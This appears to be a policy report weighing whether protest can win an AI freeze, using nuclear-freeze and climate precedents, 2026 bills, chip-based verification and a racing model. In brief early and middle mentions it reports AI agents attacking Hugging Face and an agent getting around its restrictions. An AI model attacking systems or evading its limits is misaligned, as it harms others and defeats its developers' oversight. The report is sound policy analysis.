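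Scientists had also been asking for international action. In July an assembly of Nobel laureates and others in Rome called for measures to prevent AI from improving itself unless it can be monitored and halted (Arms Control Association, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). OpenAI later proposed a US-led coalition of governments (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Experts, companies and incidents all added to the pressure in September, so street protest is the least necessary part of any explanation for the dialogue.

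Company pauses delayed frontier AI more in 2026 than any law did, though this report does not count them as policy. OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face attack, and suspended work on its most capable models again in September after another agent got around its restrictions. The company linked these decisions to the incidents.

Anthropic's pause is harder to explain. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay the start of training for its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports him saying that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first. Smaller research projects continued. The delay was a commercial risk, because Anthropic had sold its first public shares less than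 two weeks earlier. But worried customers and investors had been expecting a delay, so it might also have reassured them. Amodei also used the essay to ask for laws that would bind his competitors.

### Bills in Congress

By early December, Congress had not passed any of the major bills on frontier AI. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning new data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development.

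That second bill came closest to what the freeze campaigners want, but they can't claim credit for it. Sanders introduced it five days before Coxon resigned and almost seven weeks before the walkout, and he had supported limits on data centres long before they were popular. He plans to try again next year, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*.

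The AI measure with the best chance of passing in 2026 was a proposal to limit chip exports, which leaders of both parties supported adding to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces the proposal's momentum to a scandal over Nvidia and suspected Chinese espionage. Amodei supports the export bills, but rivalry with China explains their popularity in Congress much better than fear of losing control of AI. The limits would slow China's developers without restricting American ones.

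The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Democratic victories in the midterms and public concern had made AI safety legislation more likely. Amodei wants the government to be able to halt dangerous projects and companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train its successor. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people. If a law passes while both companies and the public are asking for regulation, it may be hard to tell which of them brought it about. The law's details could help show this, since companies and protesters want different things.

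The FRONTIER Act, a bill already under revision, would make companies report more safety incidents and submit to audits when they use AI to build AI. Lau and colleagues report that its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, may go ahead without her Republican partner, who had not agreed to her changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

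## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Researchers were comparing AI with nuclear weapons long before campaigners took the nuclear freeze as their model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules, but public protest isn't one of Hatz's categories. Much of this research is about what sort of treaty or agency might control AI, and a favourite model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. Campaigners first have to get governments to want an agreement.

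These works repeatedly cite the same differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is software rather than a physical object, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments built the bomb. AI also changes faster, and no event has produced the agreement about its dangers that Hiroshima did. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence and helps people avoid arrangements that failed. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since governments once considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

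That defence doesn't help the freeze campaigners much. The Baruch Plan may make it respectable to propose international control of AI, but the plan failed. The campaigners' case still depends on the situation with AI sharing whatever made the earlier protests work.

### Harrison's estimates

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, used a two-part framework to compare other technologies with AI. The first part covers the drivers of a technology, which are who develops it and how much scientific, strategic and commercial value it has. The second covers the motives for restraining it, such as whether the danger is present or future, whether it could be catastrophic, and whether a visible accident has already served as a warning. He then looked for technologies that had faced protest and resembled AI on some of these points, and estimated how much protest had changed the chance of each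 outcome.

His highest estimate is 40 to 70 percentage points, for changes in British climate policy in 2019. He gives 30 to 60 points for the cancellation of a Harvard geoengineering experiment that would have tested equipment for spraying sunlight-reflecting particles into the stratosphere. Europe's halt to new genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s gets 30 to 50. He gives 20 to 40 points for Reagan's change of approach to nuclear weapons, but only 5 to 15 for the treaties that followed. His lowest estimate is 1 to 10 points, for the tightening of the ozone treaty in 1990.

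These numbers are Harrison's judgements after two to four hours' research on each case, not calculations from data, and he warns that he may have missed important history. He had also taken part in AI protests, though he tried to limit the effect on his conclusions. Because he looked for cases in which protest might have mattered, his list can't show how often protest succeeds.

Harrison's estimate for Britain looks high if it means that the country would probably not have adopted net zero without the protests, since ministers had asked for advice on the target before Extinction Rebellion launched. His more specific claim, that the protests brought the target forward by one to three years, is easier to believe. For Kazakhstan he gives only 5 to 15 points, but that estimate covers the country's decision to give up its nuclear weapons. There is better evidence that protest affected nuclear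 testing, since the authorities cancelled 11 of the 18 tests planned for 1989 after people protested.

The two American nuclear estimates are consistent with each other. At the middle of each range, protest raised the chance of Reagan's change of approach by 30 percentage points and the chance of the treaties by 10. If protest affected the treaties only through Reagan, then his change of approach raised their chance by about 33 points, because 30% of 33 is roughly 10. An effect of that size is compatible with Gorbachev also having had a large influence on the treaties.

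### Does every technology spread?

Harrison was answering Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman writes that "proliferation is the default" for general-purpose technologies, which spread through the economy and lead to other inventions, as electricity did. The Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727, Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China refused British manufactures, but all eventually gave way. Suleyman treats nuclear weapons as a possible exception because they are so hard to build. He concludes that even slowing AI down may not be an option.

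Harrison replies that a technology that spreads in the long run can still be stopped for a while. This is a good reply, since most AI campaigners would welcome a delay much shorter than Japan's 300 years. But Japan needed only to control its own borders, while a country that stopped developing AI would still be exposed to whatever its rivals built.

Harrison's other reply is that electricity and the printing press are the wrong comparison, because individual inventors developed them, while a handful of very large companies are building frontier AI. That makes AI easier to regulate, because a government has only a few companies to inspect, but it also gives opponents of regulation more money. In 2023 he expected AI companies to be weaker lobbyists than the oil industry, and he was encouraged by the defeat of the biotechnology companies, which had spent over $140 million on American lobbying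 between 1998 and 2003. Leading the Future, the AI industry's political fund, said it raised nearly that much in the second half of 2025. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, and electioneering differs from lobbying, but his expectation of a modest AI lobby is out of date.

### Nine points of comparison

The table sets AI beside the two older dangers. The entries for nuclear weapons mostly describe the Cold War.

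| | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Hiroshima, then fallout in food | Floods, droughts and heatwaves | Hacking incidents and harm to some users, but no catastrophe |
| Expert agreement | Strong on what a bomb does, weaker on fallout | Strong on the cause, weaker on costs | Weak on the chance of catastrophe |
| Who builds it | Governments | Energy companies, for almost everyone | A few companies, with government encouragement |
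| Benefits to users | None in daily life | Energy, heating and transport | Help with work and study, and hopes of medical cures |
| Substitutes | Conventional forces, in part | Solar power, wind and batteries | None that match a frontier model |
| Parties needed | Two for the main treaties | Nearly every country | A few companies and perhaps a dozen or two states |
| Verification | Inspectors can count missiles | Governments can measure fuel use | Inspectors could count chips, but not easily see their use |
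| American party politics | Voters in both parties backed the freeze | A deep party split | Wary voters in both parties, but a growing split among politicians |
| Main demand | Keep the existing balance | Replace what people already use | Stop a technology that is still advancing |

### What people can see

In 2023, Harrison thought AI lacked a warning comparable to Hiroshima. It still lacks one, but the difference from nuclear weapons has narrowed since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

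*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, predicts that such incidents won't be enough. The writer recalls that after each flood or heatwave, people were shocked, then someone offered a reassuring explanation, and news coverage turned to other things. People had already played down the Hugging Face attack because it was a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off. This is a little too gloomy about 2026, because by the end of September the White House had an accord with the companies and a dialogue with China. But neither is binding, which roughly fits the essay's prediction.

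The fallout campaign suggests that the size of a disaster matters less than whether people encounter the danger in daily life. Nobody could name a child whom strontium-90 had killed, but every week parents bought milk that might contain it. The nearest equivalents in AI are chatbots that harm teenagers, threats to jobs and nearby data centres. The climate essay cites a survey by Anthropic in which 64% of people worried about job losses and 27% about AI escaping control, the lowest figure for any of the dangers.

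The 1963 test ban calmed the public without addressing the danger that worried campaigners most. A law that protected children from chatbots and kept data centres out of the suburbs might do the same for AI.

There may also never be a single event that settles the argument. CISAC compares AI to nuclear winter, the slow and uncertain breakdown of farming and other systems after a nuclear war, rather than to the explosions. On this view, the damage comes through disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of what is true. People can get used to such gradual harm, as they did to warmer summers.

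### Disagreement among experts

Several works in Hatz's review describe the lack of agreement about AI's dangers as a serious obstacle. *Notes from the other existential risk* makes the same point about climate, where scientists spent years building a consensus that reassured politicians, but AI researchers may not have that long.

The history is encouraging for campaigners because governments have acted before the science was settled. Disagreement over strontium-90 helped to keep the test ban on the agenda, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed what was causing the ozone hole. On climate change, no senator voted against the Byrd–Hagel resolution despite scientific agreement.

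The fallout and ozone campaigners could point to measurements of strontium in teeth and satellite data showing the ozone hole growing. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023) lists the lack of an objective measure of risk among the ways AI is harder than climate change, where warming can be measured. One researcher can put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 1% and an equally qualified one can put it at 50%, and no available test will show which is closer.

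### Builders, users and substitutes

A government can decide to stop building its own weapons, but when companies build the technology, either the government must be willing to fight them or they must want rules. The fossil fuel industry denied the problem for decades. Many people in the AI industry admit the risks, and Second Thoughts counted this as an advantage for AI. That advantage grew in 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for regulation.

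DuPont's support helped make the ozone treaty possible, but DuPont could give up CFCs and sell the replacement. Harrison points out that frontier models have no obvious substitute, so AI companies are much less likely to support phasing them out. The rules these companies have asked for would let them go on making their main product, perhaps more slowly. Their requests are good evidence that some regulation is possible, but do little to show that they would accept a freeze.

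People use AI for everyday tasks such as writing job applications, so they have more to lose from restrictions on it than they did from limits on nuclear weapons. Climate policy is the closer parallel, because it raised the price of things that people bought every week. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that AI is a harder case than climate: "Nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer either". A politician who votes for an AI freeze will have to answer patients who hope for the promised cures, even though those cures may never come.

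However, a freeze would leave today's models running, so users would lose only improvements they haven't yet seen. Second Thoughts also predicted that AI safety measures would cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions needed to replace the world's energy system. This is plausible for testing and audits, but a freeze would cost far more because AI companies have invested on the assumption that better models are coming.

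### Who has to agree

AI looks easier to regulate than greenhouse gas emissions in one respect, because only a few laboratories can build a frontier model, while billions of people cause emissions. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of those laboratories, much as two governments once controlled nearly all the world's nuclear weapons.

The number of organisations with advanced AI may not stay small. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) observes that a bomb requires rare materials and complicated plants, but AI models spread cheaply once a developer releases their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Makrehchi doubts that treaties can keep up. This argument is strong for existing models but weaker for the next generation, which still needs enormous data centres for training.

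Each country's participation also matters more than in climate policy. Most of the benefit of cutting emissions survives if one country refuses to join in, but much of the danger from superintelligence may remain if one country keeps working on it. Europe could get what it wanted by refusing GM crops even while farmers elsewhere planted them, and Ohio towns can do the same by refusing data centres. But a European ban on superintelligence wouldn't protect Europeans from one that a company built in California.

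Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from others. An AI freeze may face a similar obstacle. If the United States is ahead when the freeze begins, it would preserve the American lead, as the Baruch Plan would have, and China may prefer to catch up first.

### Missiles, chips and training runs

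Verification was difficult even for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the longer-range SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from the outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they emitted different neutron patterns. Inspectors could tell them apart with a detector without opening anything. Both governments could accept the result because it was a physical measurement that any trained person could repeat.

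Fujimoto and Benz say AI has no equivalent. Researchers who study the inside of a model can't yet give a verdict that all experts would accept on whether it is dangerous. An inspector could have a model's complete file and still not know what the model would do.

Many proposals for checking compliance with an AI treaty focus on specialised chips. Companies train a frontier model by running thousands of these chips together for weeks or months. Chips are physical and few firms can make the best ones, so inspectors might be able to track them as they track uranium under nuclear agreements. Hatz describes work by Baker, who studied nuclear inspections and concluded that checking an AI treaty might be no harder than what inspectors have already achieved, if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

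Counting chips wouldn't be enough, because the computing that goes into a model also depends on the chips' speed and how long they run. A company with 10,000 chips can do in 300 days what it could do in 30 days with 100,000 of the same chips. It might also divide the work among several sites. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were, since the chips used to train a new model can also be used to answer customers' questions, while a missile has no such harmless everyday use.

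A limit on the computing used in training would also become less effective as developers learned to get the same results with less. If they halved the computing needed every year, after three years they could match a banned training run with one eighth of the computing, which would fall under the limit. Nuclear inspectors did not face this problem, because an SS-20 missile they counted in 1988 was no more powerful three years later.

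Two further problems have no good nuclear parallel. Chips aren't radioactive, so a hidden stock is harder to detect than hidden uranium. A government also can't confirm that someone has deleted every copy of a file, whereas it can watch a missile being crushed.

Like the 1963 test ban, an AI agreement could be limited to activity that is easy to detect. That would mean the largest training runs, which need data centres that are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of electricity. Developers might then do more of their work in smaller runs, much as the superpowers did more of their testing underground after the ban.

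Openness to inspection is the other obstacle, as it was for Khrushchev. Companies that let foreigners examine their data centres would risk trade secrets, and some data centres will house military work. Verification of AI is therefore an unsolved problem with some promising methods, much as verification of nuclear tests was in 1958. The superpowers then took almost thirty years to agree on inspections of each other's missile sites.

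### Party politics

According to Lovely, the nuclear freeze won 59% of the vote in the first three Massachusetts districts to vote on it, in places that Reagan carried the same day. Climate change also had some of that cross-party appeal before the American parties moved apart. AI could still draw support from both parties or come to divide them.

Two columns published on the conservative site Townhall in September 2026 show how open the matter still was. *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria* (Townhall, 2026) accused Democrats of adopting AI as a new crisis to blame on Trump before the midterms, after earlier panics over population and the climate. It also listed failed treaties, from the League of Nations to the Paris Agreement, to argue that seeking another would be foolish. The list leaves out the Montreal Protocol and the test ban. Two days later, *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us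 How to Control Existential Technology* (Maness, 2026) recommended applying the lessons of nuclear policy to AI.

The freeze campaigners' alliances lean clearly to the left. Irreplaceable listed 18 partners for its October walkout, including the Women's March, National Nurses United, two environmental groups besides Sunrise, and Schools Drop ICE, which opposes Trump's immigration police. The 1980s campaign had the support of Catholic bishops and retired admirals. A progressive coalition can still organise a good walkout, but it will have a harder time reaching Republican senators.

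Voters haven't divided in the same way, since large majorities in both parties want children's safety put ahead of the industry's growth. On climate, though, politicians' statements moved opinion more than science or the weather did. Trump has already told his supporters that there is a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. If Republican voters come to associate the issue with his opponents, AI will resemble climate change more than the nuclear freeze.

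### Standing still

Like Forsberg's proposed nuclear freeze, an AI freeze would not require either country to give up anything it already had. In this respect, it is a much easier demand to accept than one that people replace their cars and boilers.

But a freeze on weapons preserved a balance that officials understood. Each side knew roughly what its missiles could do and would still be able to destroy the other. Nobody knows what the next AI models could do, so each government would give up an advantage it can't estimate. The balance in AI is also less stable, since researchers could improve their methods on existing chips during a freeze.

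Harrison's cases suggest that protest works best against a technology that hardly anyone uses yet. Two of his highest estimates are for geoengineering experiments and GM crops, and people gave up very little when these stopped. He also says that universities give way to public pressure more easily than companies with large investments do. By that reasoning, the best time to protest against frontier AI was the 2010s, when much of the research was still in universities. Nobody uses superintelligence yet, but the companies trying to build it already have many customers.

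### Is there enough time?

The earlier campaigns took between ten months and almost eight years to reach the policy that people now credit to them. The table applies those intervals to AI, counting first from the open letter of March 2023 and then from the walkout of October 2026.

| Campaign and later policy | Time taken | Same time from March 2023 | Same time from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
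| First British school strikes would follow Thunberg's of August 2018; net zero law, June 2019 | 10 months | 2024 | 2027 |
| Big Ask, May 2005; Climate Change Act, autumn 2008 | About 3½ years | 2026 | 2030 |
| SANE's first advertisement, November 1957; test ban, August 1963 | 5 years 9 months | 2028 | 2032 |
| Forsberg's "Call", April 1980; INF Treaty, December 1987 | 7 years 8 months | 2030 | 2034 |

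Whether these dates are soon enough depends on how fast AI advances. Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If he is right about the timing, a campaign that took off in 2026 has to move faster than the Big Ask, which had only one government to persuade. At the pace of the two nuclear campaigns, it would succeed too late. Second Thoughts, in 2023, expected the really serious risks to come in the middle and long run, and advised campaigners to build organisations and be patient. If superintelligence arrives in 2045, even a campaign at Forsberg's pace would leave eleven years to put an agreement into effect.

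The intervals probably make protest look more effective than it was. They leave out the campaigns that never got a policy, and the shortest interval ended with a law that officials were already preparing.

Some official responses came much sooner. Nine months after SANE's first advertisement, Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests, and Reagan's talks on long-range weapons opened about two years after Forsberg published her proposal. If time is short, the 1958 moratorium is a more useful model than the 1963 treaty, because it needed no ratification and the governments could start it almost at once. But it lasted less than three years, so a similar moratorium on AI would help only if researchers or diplomats used the time well.

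Short-term forecasts create a political risk. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* recalls that Thunberg shared a post in 2018 which her opponents took to mean that humanity had until 2023 to solve climate change. When 2023 came, the activist Charlie Kirk and others pointed out that humanity had survived. Coxon put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, which is compatible with an 80% chance of no catastrophe, but if none occurs, few of his opponents will remember the percentage.

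### Does alarm speed up the race?

Critics such as Landau-Taylor say that alarm about AI has made governments and companies want it more. A warning about superintelligence contains two claims, that it would be enormously powerful and that nobody could control it. People who believe only the first claim have a reason to build it before their rivals do.

In 1939 Leo Szilard helped draft a letter, signed by Einstein, telling President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The warning helped to start the American programme, and Szilard later petitioned against using the bomb it produced. But the warning went to one president rather than to a frightened public. There is weaker support for Boyer's claim that public fear fed the arms race after 1945.

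Military writers also write about AI's power. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* discusses superintelligence as a possible "wonder weapon" and quotes a report that the only country to have it "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". Asked about slowing down, Trump replied, "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). His administration had already compared the urgency of its AI programme to that of the Manhattan Project. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers.

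This doesn't show that campaigners caused the race. Commercial rivalry and fear of China would explain most of it, and Trump dismisses the warnings of catastrophe. He seems to have taken the claim about power at least as much from people selling AI, or from AI's obvious usefulness, as from people who want to stop AI.

Experts can also profit from the dangers they describe. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) discusses a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson about Cold War scientists who argued for arms control while they gained money and influence through "development without deployment", research on weapons that might never be used. AI companies that warn about their own products are in a similar position. A freeze would end this arrangement, but publicly funded safety research might extend it.

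Defenders of alarm reply that fear makes agreement possible if both sides share it. The physicist Max Tegmark says that "An AGI race is a suicide race", and a government that believes this would not want to win it. AGI means artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as a person across most tasks.

Suppose a government values winning the race to build superintelligence at +10, losing it at −10, both countries stopping at 0, and a catastrophe that kills everyone at −100. Let *p* be the chance that building superintelligence causes that catastrophe, whoever builds it.

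If its rival stops, a government that goes ahead alone can expect 10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*, which is above zero only when *p* is less than about 9%. Below that level the government is tempted to cheat on any agreement, but above it the government prefers to stop as long as its rival does too, and the example supports Tegmark.

But if the rival goes ahead, stopping brings −10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*. Racing with an even chance of winning brings −100 × *p*, which is better. So even a very frightened government may keep racing if it expects its rival to race. This assumes that a second competitor adds nothing to the danger. If competition makes both sides careless, a frightened government has more reason to drop out.

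Fear can make both sides want to end a race they had each wanted to win, but only if both are afraid and each can check what the other is doing. If Washington puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and Beijing puts it at 2%, Beijing still wants to win and Washington has little reason to stop. A campaign that alarms only American voters could leave the two governments in that position. American campaigners can do little about opinion in Beijing, which gives them a strong reason to support talks between Chinese and American scientists as well as marches at home.
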